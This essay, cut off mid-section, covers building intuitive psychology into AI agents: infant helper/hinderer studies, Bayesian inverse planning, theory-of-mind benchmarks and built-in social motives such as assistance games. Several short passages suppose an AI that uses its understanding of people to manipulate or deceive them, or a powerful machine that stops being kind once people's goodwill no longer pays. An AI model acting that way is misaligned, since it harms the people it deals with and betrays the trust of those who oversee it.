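# Building Intuitive Psychology and Social Evaluation into AI Agents

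## What intuitive psychology, social evaluation and built-in priors are

Intuitive psychology is the everyday ability to explain and predict what others do in terms of their goals, beliefs and preferences. Social evaluation is judging an agent as good or bad, or as one to approach or avoid, based on how it treats others. A short scene that developmental psychologists show to infants illustrates both. A round shape tries to climb a hill and slides back. In one version, a second shape pushes it up to the top from below; in another, a third shape pushes it down to the bottom from above. Although the shapes are only pieces of painted wood, a viewer immediately sees a climber with a goal, a helper and a hinderer. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to know whether a designer could build the same tendency into a machine, as structure that exists before the machine learns anything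 from its own experience.

The pushes count as helping or hindering largely because of how the scene is staged. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes a climber with plastic eyes that point fixedly uphill. It gets a third of the way up the steep part, falls back, then gets two thirds of the way. It slows as it rises and speeds up as it drops, as a body struggling against gravity would. If the climber is replaced with an eyeless block that never moves by itself, the same pushes no longer help or hinder anybody.

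Adults mostly agree on how to interpret such scenes. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people animations of two simple shapes moving among walls and objects. Participants judged whether the relation between the shapes was friendly, neutral or adversarial, and were correct 89% of the time. They identified the shapes' goals correctly 78% of the time. When the researchers split the participants into random halves, the two halves gave nearly the same average answers.

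### Expectation, evaluation and motive

"Understanding" the hill scene can mean several different things, which are easily confused. A viewer may have an expectation about behaviour, such as that the climber will try again or keep away from the shape that knocked it down. A viewer may also make an evaluation, judging one pusher good and the other bad. And a viewer may have a motive, such as wanting the climber to reach the top, perhaps enough to lift it there.

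Any of these can occur without the others. A chess player expects the opponent's best reply and hopes it won't come. A spectator can admire a rescuer without helping. The infant studies hint at a similar separation. In the experiment that Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) reported in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, both 6- and 10-month-olds reached for the helper. But only the 10-month-olds looked longer, a sign of surprise, when the climber later approached the hinderer, as Kasperbauer (2012) recounts in *Social Evaluations of 7- and 8-Month-Old Infants*. Several larger studies have since failed to find the preference for helpers. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior*, add that an infant could feel warmly about what the helper did without expecting the helper to be nice next time.

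Intuitive psychology consists of expectations about how agents will behave, and it ranges from basic to fuller forms. *AGENT* (2021) tests how well machines grasp the basics, including goals, efficient action, physical constraints and the trade-off between costs and rewards. It does not test understanding of false beliefs, which young children cannot yet handle in the standard tasks. The fuller ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and intends, including false beliefs, is usually called theory of mind.

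Motives are harder to identify, because different motives can lead to the same helpful act. In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) measured two-year-olds' pupils as a sign of arousal. The children responded much the same whether they helped a person themselves or watched somebody else do it, and differently when nobody helped. The psychologists concluded that the children wanted the person helped and did not need the credit. In *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017) ask whether such children care about the other person's welfare or just like joining in. A designer copying the motive would have to choose between these two, which would produce quite different machines.

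### Priors and Bayes' rule

The movements on the hill do not settle what they mean. Maybe the shape that pushed from below wanted the summit for itself and the climber was in the way. To get from movement to meaning a viewer has to bring something along, and a prior is exactly that: what a system assumes before it sees the evidence at hand. Bayes' rule gives the consistent way to combine the two. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*,

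$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here *P(h)* is the prior, the degree of belief in the hypothesis before seeing the data. *P(d|h)* is the likelihood, how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses under consideration and makes the resulting beliefs add up to one. One should therefore believe a hypothesis to the extent that it was plausible beforehand and would have led one to expect the data.

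An example with made-up numbers shows how much the prior can matter. After pushing the climber to the top, the second shape turns round and goes back down. Suppose the chance of its going back down is 0.8 if it wanted to help and 0.1 if it wanted to reach the summit. A viewer who began with even odds now gives helping a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89. A viewer who thought help unlikely, with a prior of 0.1, ends up at about 0.47 after the same scene. A viewer with no concept of one agent acting for another's sake has, in effect, a prior of zero, which no number of such scenes can raise.

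That last case bears on what "built in" can mean. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, argues that every learner, human or machine, must start with a space of hypotheses it can represent. She compares this to an English typewriter with endless paper, which can produce *The Tempest* and any number of new documents, but never a poem in Russian. If she is right, the idea of a learner with nothing built in is incoherent, and the sensible dispute is over what is built in and how much.

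A prior can be learned or built in. For an adult who watches the hill scene, decades of experience with people serve as a prior. In AI design, a built-in prior is one that someone deliberately put into the system, not one the system learned.

### Where a designer can put one

The most direct place to build in a prior is the model of the world, the part of a system that represents how things behave. Ying and colleagues built a program of this kind alongside their experiment. Each hypothesis it considers specifies the two shapes' goals, their relationship and their strengths, with a separate prior for each. The researchers wrote the list of 36 possible goals. The notion of a goal is built in because the program's hypotheses include goals before any shape has moved.

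Several writers want general-purpose AI systems to start with built-in priors drawn from developmental psychology. Core knowledge is the hypothesis that infants begin with a few specialised systems of knowledge, one of them about agents. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recommends without qualification that general AI systems "hard-code" core knowledge principles as priors. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) treats them as constraints on which world models a learner should consider, and cites work in which agents with such constraints followed a more human-like learning trajectory on Atari video games than agents without them. The list of core systems is not settled; the first paper counts four and the second at least seven.

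Designers can also build social motives into the reward function. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, and the reward function is the rule that scores what happens. Two agents with identical models of the world will learn to do opposite things on the hill if one is rewarded when the climber gets up and the other when the climber falls. In both cases the social motive is built in, provided the designer wrote the reward in advance. If an agent is instead rewarded only for coins and discovers that grateful climbers hand them over, it learns to help without a built-in social motive, and would presumably stop helping if it no longer received coins for it.

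The wiring of a neural network, called its architecture, can also carry assumptions. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so even before training it treats a triangle on the left much like one on the right. A social counterpart might have a separate compartment for each agent in view, with a slot for what that agent wants. The separation would be built in because it would remain regardless of what the network learned. The slot might never come to represent a goal, though, since wiring seems better at leaving room for a concept than at supplying one.

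Some evidence suggests that people overrate the importance of a network's design. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared four common designs by training 430 networks. (Inductive bias is everything besides the data that influences what a learner concludes.) One task was to learn a simple concept from five examples. With random starting weights and 200 training steps, accuracy ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the design and the data format. When the researchers first tuned the starting weights on many related tasks, every design reached 82% to 86% after a single step, and the differences between designs mostly disappeared. However, all the designs failed badly on tasks very different from those used for tuning.

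Such tuning can build in a prior through the training data. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this deliberately. They wrote a prior over simple artificial languages as a Bayesian model, drew many languages from it, and trained a network on those until its starting weights suited languages of that kind. On 56 languages not in its training data, the network learned from nearly as few examples as a purpose-built Bayesian learner. A network of the same design without this preparation needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian learner. Nobody seems to have a reason in principle why the method should work only for language. A designer could write a model of agents that help and hinder, generate a million invented hill scenes from it, and train a network on those first.

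A prior of that kind is hard to classify as built in or learned, because the network did learn it from data. It is reasonable to call it built in if somebody specified the assumption first and then made the data to match. A network that absorbs the same assumption from a vast store of human writing has only learned it, since nobody chose those texts to instil that one idea.

### Why alignment needs more than prediction

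Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people want them to pursue, and part of the difficulty is finding out what those goals are. Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer what someone wants from their behaviour by looking for a reward function that would make their actions a sensible choice. Korinek and Balwit (2022) give an everyday example in *Aligned with Whom?*. A driver who sees a person walk straight up to a crosswalk infers that the person means to cross, which is much more efficient than extrapolating from the movement of their legs. In the ideal case, one can translate freely between goals and actions, but real people have several aims whose weights shift over time, and their behaviour may not fit any consistent set of preferences.

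A machine that could do reward inference perfectly would not necessarily be aligned. The hinderer on the hill needs this skill as much as the helper does, because it has to know that the climber is trying to get up the hill in order to block it on purpose. A system that predicted people very well could serve them, manipulate them or ignore them. An aligned agent therefore has to know what people want and also treat helping them differently from harming them.

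Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes account of everyone it affects. For example, a recommendation system might maximise engagement on a social network, as its owner intended, but make politics more polarised. Similarly, an assistant that faithfully helped the hinderer keep the climber at the bottom of the hill would be directly aligned, despite the harm to the climber. This distinction is one reason the infants' choices interest people outside psychology. In a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom stress that the infant judges as an "unaffected, unrelated (and therefore unbiased) third party". A machine that judged this way would at least take account of what happened to the climber, whoever its operator was.

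### The 2016 proposal and three views

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made the best-known case for giving machines an intuitive psychology in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They began with the gap in learning speed between people and machines. A neural network of the time had played the video game Frostbite for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional player reached after two hours. Later versions came close to the human score but still needed hundreds of hours. A newcomer who watches an expert for a few minutes notices that the expert avoids the birds and infers that they are dangerous, without losing a life to one. Lake and colleagues called the abilities that allow such fast learning "start-up software" and named two, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology.

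Lake and colleagues also preferred a model in which agents have beliefs and goals and plan accordingly. A machine could instead rely on cues, such as a rule that whoever blocks another's path is bad, but the rule would need many exceptions. Blocking an agent is good if the agent is a known villain, or if it is heading for a box that contains something harmful it doesn't know about. If the agent knows about the harm and wants the box anyway, the blocker is being paternalistic. In a model of beliefs and goals, these exceptions follow from the model itself. Their example was a video-game sidekick that has to fight, heal or clear a path as the moment requires.

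The proposal would give the sidekick a model of agents, which it could use to work out what would help the player, but the wish to help would still come from the game's designer. Lake and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether this model and their other ingredients are innate, built in or learned, as long as the learner has them when it meets a new task.

That leaves room for three views. The first is that designers should build in a model of agents as planners with goals and beliefs, and let the system infer the particulars of each person it meets. The second is that a model of agents is not enough, and designers should also build in social drives, which are innate rewards tied to other people, such as pleasure when they are pleased or when they approve. The third is that designers don't need to build in either, because a system trained on enough human language, behaviour and feedback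 will learn both to understand people and to care how they fare.

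## The case for building in a model of agents as planners

The idea that designers should build in a model of agents comes mostly from people who study how minds work. Elizabeth Spelke and Moira Dillon run experiments with infants. Joshua Tenenbaum, Tomer Ullman and Brenden Lake write computer models of human reasoning, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs more innate structure. They argue that a learner that assumes others pursue goals efficiently can form sensible expectations about a stranger within seconds, and that those expectations still hold when the scene looks different, whereas a learner that relies on surface cues needs a new cue, or an exception to an old one, each time the scene changes.

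They differ on what is innate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) quotes an email in which Spelke lists at least six systems of core knowledge. The system for agents covers intentions, actions, costs and benefits, and what an agent can perceive, but it has "no notion of communication, cooperation, sharing". She assigns social beings and their engagement with one another to a separate system. If she is right, an infant's model of agents covers the climber on the hill but may not cover the helper.

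Dillon and Lake commit to less. *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), which they co-wrote, suggests that machines may have to begin with what infants can already do, but leaves open whether engineers should build this in or let the machines learn it.

### Marcus's argument for innate structure

Marcus's argument is the most general, and it concerns innate structure of any kind. He treats cognition as a function of four things:

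$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k*, and only a minimal *a*, such as a rule for adjusting connections after a reward.

Marcus's test case is DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves. DeepMind described the Go program as starting "tabula rasa", but Marcus points out that its programmers had supplied the rules, the board, a procedure for searching through a tree of possible moves, and a convolutional network. They also gave the Go program a way to exploit the board's symmetry, and left this out for chess, where rotating the board changes the game. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had much less built in. Marcus suspects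 that it would have failed at Go, though he had no result to cite.

Marcus admits that his positive case is the weaker half of his argument. Nobody had searched systematically for innate knowledge that would help across many kinds of task. His argument also isn't specific to agents. In a 2017 debate he proposed ten candidates for innate structure, including objects, causality and cost-benefit analysis. His opponent Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus wrote only after the debate that the ability to infer others' intentions perhaps belonged on the list too.

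The best-known reply to this line of thought is "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit more computing power have beaten, by a wide margin, methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, answered that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, are closed-ended, whereas common sense is open-ended. His evidence was the mistakes of GPT-2, a language model of the time, which was told that someone had left their clothes at the dry cleaner's and placed them "at my mom's house". Later language models handle such questions easily, so this evidence no longer holds. A case for building in a model of agents now has to rest on more specific results, and the most specific ones concern a method called inverse planning.

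### How inverse planning works

Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goal by asking which goal would make its actions sensible. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, calls the underlying idea "intuitive economics". People explain someone's actions by finding the beliefs and desires that would make those actions look most rational. For this to work, the observer only has to expect people to be roughly rational, and to be right about this often enough.

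The calculation begins with the agent's side. Suppose an agent in situation *s* has goal *g*, and each available action *a* has a utility *U*, a number for how well the action serves the goal. The model assumes that the agent chooses actions with probabilities

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, U(a, s, g)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, U(a', s, g)\big)}$$

The agent is more likely to take better actions but sometimes takes a worse one, and the number β sets how often. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more often. At β = 1, an action is about 2.7 times as likely as one whose utility is one unit lower.

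Most actions matter because of where they lead. A step towards a door is worth taking only if something desirable lies behind it. Modellers therefore describe the situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions, the chance of moving from one state to another, and the reward in each state. A planning algorithm then works out the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts well from there on. This total replaces *U* in the formula.

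The observer runs the calculation backwards. Having seen a series of actions, the observer applies Bayes' rule to each candidate goal:

$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_T) \propto P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

Each observed action raises the probability of the goals that would have made it likely. The prior over goals, *P(g)*, can be quite uninformative. Most of the built-in knowledge is in the planner, which supplies the probability of each action given each goal.

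Utility has two parts, reward and cost. Psychologists call people's everyday reasoning about others in these terms the naive utility calculus. It lets an observer infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort the agent will make to reach it. Suppose an agent climbs a medium-sized wall to reach a ball but turns back at a high one, and climbs a low wall to reach a cube but turns back at a medium one. The ball must be worth at least the cost of climbing the medium wall, and the cube must be worth less than that. The observer can therefore infer that the agent prefers the ball without seeing it choose between the two. Infants of about ten months seem to draw this inference.

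### Helping and hindering as kinds of utility

So far the goals concern objects and places. In 2009 Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, added social goals by letting one agent's reward depend on another's. If *i* is the climber and *j* the agent beside it, the reward of *j* is

$$R_j(S, A_j) = \rho\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(S, A_i)\big] - c(S, A_j)$$

The expectation is what *j* believes the climber will gain in state *S*, and *c* is the cost of *j*'s own action. The number ρ measures how much *j* cares about the climber relative to its own effort; it is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. The definition works across different scenes because it does not specify an action such as pushing. The planner may find that a helper should push in one scene, move a boulder in another, and get out of the way in a third.

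In a small example based on the hill scene, with invented numbers, the second shape can push the climber up, stay put, or push it down. These options have utilities of +1, 0 and −1 for a helper, −1, 0 and +1 for a hinderer, and 0 throughout for a neutral agent. With β = 1, a helper pushes up with probability *e*/(*e* + 1 + 1/*e*), or about 0.67. The other probabilities follow in the same way.

| Type of agent | Push up | Stay | Push down |
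|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Neutral | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hinderer | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

An observer who starts with equal priors and sees one push up calculates the probability of "helper" by dividing the helper's entry in that column by the column's total. The result is about 0.61, compared with 0.31 for "neutral" and 0.08 for "hinderer". After a second push up, the observer squares the entries before dividing, and the probability of "helper" rises to about 0.79. Doing nothing is also evidence, because if the shape stays put once, "neutral" becomes the most likely reading, at 0.41.

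These answers depend on the assumptions. With β = 2, a single push gives "helper" a probability of 0.71. With β = 1 and no neutral type, one push gives it 0.88. An observer will read too much into one push if it overestimates how consistently others act, and will confidently settle on a wrong motive if the true one isn't on its list.

The example also makes the inference easier by stating what the climber wants. Ullman and colleagues had their model infer both agents' goals together. They made 24 animated scenes of a maze containing a flower and a tree. A small agent wanted one of the two, and its moves failed about 40% of the time. A large agent, which could push the small one around, either wanted the flower or the tree itself, or wanted to help or hinder the small agent. Each scene yielded four clips of different lengths, and 20 adults judged the large agent's goal in all 96 clips.

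For comparison, the researchers built a model that used ten visual cues, such as how far the large agent had just moved and how close it was to the small one. They fitted the cue weights to the participants' own judgements, which should have favoured the cue model. Overall, the two models performed similarly, with correlations with human judgements of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for cues. The cue model was slightly better at identifying when the large agent wanted the flower or the tree. But it was poor at distinguishing helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.73 for inverse planning. In many clips where people were sure, it rated helping and hindering as about equally likely.

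The cue model also transferred poorly between types of scene. Half the scenes contained a boulder that the large agent could move. When the researchers fitted the model to the scenes without boulders and tested it on those with boulders, its correlation with people's judgments fell to 0.42, and in the opposite direction it fell to 0.36. Weights that suited one set of scenes suited the other badly, which is what the advocates predict, though on a small scale.

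The cue model may have been a weak comparison, however. Its ten cues include the small agent's distance from each goal, but not whether that distance is shrinking, which is probably the most obvious sign of help. Adding this cue might have closed some of the gap.

The planning model's judgments sometimes differ from people's. In one scene the large agent pushes the small one once towards the flower and then wanders off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. The model did not, because the small agent was already so close to the flower that a rational helper would not have bothered to push. The researchers noted a related gap. Their modelled helper acts only if the other agent has some chance of success, whereas people often help with causes they think are hopeless. Apparently people give some credit for the gesture itself, which a model based only on results leaves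 out.

### Tests against neural networks

The maze experiment compared inverse planning with a list of cues chosen by hand. A more important rival today is a neural network that finds its own cues in data, and much of the work comparing inverse planning with such networks grew out of a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. In October 2018, the agency published *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), which proposed two systems. One would read the web like a research librarian. The other would learn from experience like a child, building models of objects, agents and places, and researchers would test it against the milestones that psychologists have charted for the first 18 months of life.

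Gunning also explains why earlier attempts to write common sense into machines by hand had disappointed. The most ambitious project, Cyc, had spent 35 years encoding it in logic. Cyc covered a great deal, but its concepts never quite matched human ones, and developers found it too complex to use. Advocates of core knowledge can answer that Cyc's makers tried to write down common sense in general, whereas they want to build in only a few abstract assumptions, which is a fair distinction as long as the number stays small.

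DARPA money supported *AGENT*, the set of tests of basic intuitive psychology. Each trial in *AGENT* first shows an agent's usual behaviour in one or more short 3D animations. A test video then shows the same agent doing something either expected or surprising. This is a violation-of-expectation test, which infers what a viewer expects from its surprise at an event that breaks the expectation. A model gives each video a surprise rating, and its score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the surprising video higher, so guessing yields 50%. There are four kinds of scenario:

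- **Goal preferences.** An agent that has always gone to one object should still do so when the objects swap places.
- **Action efficiency.** An agent that used to jump over a wall should walk straight ahead once the wall is gone.
- **Unobserved constraints.** If an agent jumps while partly hidden behind a screen, removing the screen should reveal something worth jumping over.
- **Cost-reward trade-offs.** An agent should choose the object for which it has accepted greater effort, as in the example of the ball and the cube.

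The researchers compared a Bayesian inverse planner with a neural network designed for theory of mind. When the training data covered every type of trial, both did about as well as people. The planner scored 96%, the network 90% and an individual human observer 91%. When the researchers held back one type of trial from training and tested on that type, the planner still scored 94%, but the network fell to 65%. When they held back a whole scenario, the planner scored 94% and the network 71%.

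The network's errors look like those of a system that has learned cues. In some goal-preference trials, the agent always moved away from whichever object lay behind the harder obstacle, so the network could predict the agent's path without using the agent's preferences. In another type of trial, the surprising video showed the agent passing through a wall. A network trained without that type got only 5% of the video pairs right, so it nearly always rated passing through the wall as less surprising than the other video.

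The planner's one clear weakness was that it misestimated the cost of jumping when trained on some of the training sets. It then predicted that the agent would walk round a low wall when the agent actually jumped over it. Even a built-in planner has to estimate some quantities from data, and it makes systematic errors when those estimates are wrong.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) presents a harder test of generalisation, again with DARPA funding. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Each episode has eight introductory trials and one test trial. Models may first train on 28,000 background episodes, which contain all the elements of the test but never in the same combination. For example, one set shows an agent consistently choosing the same one of two objects right beside it, and another shows an agent travelling across the grid to a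 single object. The preference test combines the two, because the agent has to travel to the object it likes.

Three neural networks learned the background tasks well but mostly failed to combine them. Two usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object the agent had chosen eight times before. The third did worse than guessing because it had learned where the favourite object used to be and predicted that the agent would return there.

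*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) then applied inverse planning to the same episodes. "Hierarchical" means that the model has priors about what each agent is like, as well as beliefs about what it wants in the present trial. For each agent, the model estimates a set of preferences and a value of β, which here measures efficiency. Both estimates become more certain over the introductory trials. If the prior is flat over two objects and the agent clearly chooses the blue one eight times, the probability that it will choose blue again is 9/10. When a new agent appears, the probability returns to 1/2, because the preference belonged to the first agent. The model rates a test trial as implausible if the trial forces a large change in the estimated goal or efficiency, or if the movements themselves are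 hard to explain.

| Task set | What the viewer should expect | Three neural networks | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The agent goes to its favourite object, even in a new place | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | One agent's preference does not carry over to another | 48–50% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goals | The agent takes the other object only if its favourite is walled off | 74–82% | 99.7% |
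| Instrumental actions | The agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its goal | 67–80% | 98.5% |
| Efficiency | An agent takes the shortest path, unless it has been inefficient before | 83–89% | 96.0% |

Some of the networks' better averages overstate their ability. On the instrumental-action tasks, they scored about 99% when the barrier was missing, because going straight to the object was then correct. When the barrier sometimes blocked the object, they scored between 47% and 63%.

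### How the infants did

Stojnić and colleagues tested whether babies would pass the benchmark by showing the animations to 11-month-olds over video calls and timing how long they looked at each ending. They divided the material into six tasks and tested 58 infants in the main experiment, with 47 to 49 in each task.

The infants showed clear expectations in two of the six tasks. They looked longer when an agent switched to a new object, and when an efficient agent took a needlessly long path. A smaller first experiment had found the same two effects. In the tasks with a second agent, an inaccessible goal or a key, their looking times did not reliably differ between the endings. They also did not clearly distinguish an agent that had always been inefficient from one that had been efficient. The researchers suggest that these tasks may have been unusually hard, for example because the arrangement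 of obstacles changed between the introduction and the test, and because the infants had no experience of what the key did.

The neural networks did not resemble the infants. They expected agents to move efficiently, even more strongly than the infants did, but none expected agents to pursue objects rather than places. Stojnić and colleagues also measured the distance between each network's pattern of surprise across the six tasks and the infants' pattern. The distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.49. An imaginary model with no expectations had a distance of 0.14, which is closer to the infants than any of the networks.

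That last comparison counts against the networks, but it is also a problem for the Bayesian model. A system that scores 99% on the benchmark has strong expectations in several tasks where 11-month-olds showed none, so it matches the researchers' theory of what infants know, and common sense, more closely than it matches infants. This is not a drawback for an engineer, but it means the result supports the claim that people start life with these particular priors less strongly than the scores suggest.

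### What the planners received in advance

The main objection to these victories is that the winning models were given most of the answer in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model took the positions and identities of all the shapes from data files rather than from the animations themselves. The researchers wrote the rules of the grid by hand, including what the key does to the barrier, and supplied a standard search algorithm that finds the most efficient path to any goal. They built in the assumptions that goals are objects and that an agent drops an object from its options if it cannot reach it. They also smoothed zigzag paths into diagonals and removed the frames in which a barrier gradually faded.

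The researchers also had to tune the final plausibility scores. The benchmark's training set contains no implausible examples, so they generated 220 episodes of their own for this. The neural networks never received implausible examples. The table therefore compares networks that had to infer what was happening from pixels or actions with a system that was given nearly everything except what each agent liked and how efficient it was.

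Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' reply is partly convincing. They concede that the engineering work is the chief drawback, and that it grows as environments become more realistic and goals more complex. But they report that a variant that converted 3D scenes into symbols by itself performed about as well on DARPA's version of the test, which suggests that reading data files was convenient but not necessary.

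*AGENT* offers a better answer, because its neural network received the same information about the scene as the planner: the position, size, colour and category of every object. The network still generalised far worse, so ready-made symbols cannot explain the gap in that test. Unlike the network, the planner could compute what an agent should do in a new place and had a physics engine that simulates how bodies move.

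It is harder to tell which of those two was responsible. Ying and colleagues provide some evidence with a program that judges the goals and relations of two shapes. For each hypothesis about the shapes, the program plans and physically simulates what would follow, compares the result with the real movements, and revises the hypothesis where the two differ most. Its judgements of goals correlated with people's at 0.82, and its judgements of relations at 0.78. For a version with a planner but no physics, the correlations were below 0.6. When the two shapes had unrelated goals, this version identified the goals only 35% of the time, although it could usually tell that the relation was neutral. A model of agents as planners seems to be much less useful without a model of what their bodies can do.

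The same experiment tested two systems without a built-in planner: a graph neural network and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. Both systems' judgments correlated with people's at less than 0.6. In scenes where the shapes pulled one object in different directions, the graph network got the relation wrong every time, often because it classified a tug-of-war as teamwork. The full program identified the relation correctly in 91% of these scenes. It was less accurate on goals, with 59% correct compared with 76% for people, because it tended to interpret a shape that wanted the object for itself as trying to thwart the other.

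### Beyond small worlds

Even the most complete of these programs handles only flat shapes and 36 possible goals, and Ying and colleagues say that it runs too many simulations to explain how people understand such scenes at a glance. To be useful to an AI agent that deals with real people, inverse planning needs to become faster, and it needs a source of possible goals.

An AI can infer a person's goal with less computation if it assumes that the person plans only a few steps ahead. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes an algorithm that MIT researchers wrote in 2020 using this assumption. The algorithm guesses an agent's next few steps under each possible goal, discards the guesses that turn out wrong, and continues from the rest. It ran 20 to 150 times faster than an older method that computes complete plans in advance, and it inferred the right goal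 75% of the time.

A second benefit of the short horizon is that it allows for mistakes. In a well-known experiment, an 18-month-old watches a man with his arms full of books bump against a closed cabinet, and goes to open the doors. An observer who expects the man to think only a step or two ahead can see that he wanted to put the books inside and forgot he would need a free hand, whereas one who expects perfect planning might conclude that he wanted to bump into the cabinet. But the MIT algorithm has also been limited to fairly small problems with a fixed set of goals.

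Since at least 2023, researchers have also used language models to supply parts of inverse-planning models that they used to write by hand. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about what an agent believes and wants, and estimates how likely the agent's actions would be under each. A Bayesian calculation then uses these estimates to work out how probable each hypothesis is. On a task modelled on earlier inverse-planning studies, this method came close to the best possible answers and did better than language models alone, including models prompted to reason step by step. It also improved the results of small language models that are usually bad at such tasks. A very capable model may benefit less because it makes fewer errors.

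The same division of labour works for agents with incomplete or false beliefs. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) represents an agent's belief as probabilities for where each object might be, and updates them as the agent looks around. The language model estimates how likely each action is, given a goal and a belief. The program sums the logarithms of these likelihoods over the whole sequence of actions and picks the goal with the highest total.

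*AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of model, so a researcher doesn't have to decide in advance whether a scene calls for beliefs as well as goals. Given a question about someone's state of mind, the program starts with the latest moment in the story and a small set of mental variables, perhaps only a goal. It uses a language model to calculate an answer and scores how useful the simple model of the person's mind is. If adding another variable, such as a belief, would raise the score, the program adds it. If the score is still too low, it goes back a step in time and tries again.

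The hybrids also bring in social knowledge that earlier planners lacked. A grid can represent the effort of walking across a room, but not the awkwardness of asking a stranger for a bite of a sandwich. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) considers physical effort and the value of the goal, but adds penalties that depend on how two people are related, using a language model for the parts that vary with context. This model matched people's judgements best of those the study compared. It can also infer that two people are probably close if they readily do something that would be awkward between strangers.

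These systems keep the built-in part of inverse planning small. The designer still decides that agents have goals and beliefs, that they weigh costs against rewards, and that the system should use Bayes' rule to choose among explanations. Nearly everything else, including what people tend to want and what they find embarrassing, comes from a network trained on human writing. This answers the complaint that somebody would have to write out all the social knowledge by hand. It also means the hybrids succeed partly because a language model has already learned a great deal about people that nobody had to build in.

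## The case for building in social motives

In Ullman and colleagues' formula for helping and hindering, the helper and the hinderer differ only in the weight each gives to the climber's gain. A better model of the climber does not change that weight, so an agent that inferred goals perfectly could still be a highly effective hinderer. People who want to build in social motives start from this gap between understanding others and caring about them. A designer who supplies only a model of other agents leaves it to chance whether the system will care about them.

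Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues rely heavily on theory of mind in their research roadmap, *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, but they write that "empathy alone does not guarantee benevolence or safety". By empathy they mean only the ability to represent what goes on in another agent's mind, which a competitor could use to manipulate or deceive.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks an agent with no special motive to be kind would not stay kind. Such an agent might learn to be nice to the people it lives among, because it will usually do better that way. But *Social drives 1* describes a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward, and argues that a learner drops the desire once it stops predicting reward. By this argument, the agent that helps climbers only for their coins would stop helping if the coins stopped. A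 machine much more powerful than people would have little to gain from their goodwill, so it would presumably stop being kind early.

A designer can add the missing motive either by defining the agent's objective directly in terms of what it infers others want, or by writing rewards that teach the agent, over time, to care about people.

### Putting other people's preferences into the objective

The best-known version of the explicit approach is the assistance game, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley developed. In this game, a human and a machine receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The machine starts with a prior over the human's possible preferences and updates it as it watches the human act. Its built-in motive to help stays fixed as it learns what would help.

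This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer. Suppose it sees the climber halfway up the hill. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the climber would welcome a push, which would be worth +1, and a 30% chance that the climber wants to get up alone, in which case a push would be worth −2. Pushing at once has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the machine offers a push and lets the climber refuse, the expected value is 0.7, because the bad case never happens. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of an action to the human,

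$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U, 0)\big] \;\geq\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\big)$$

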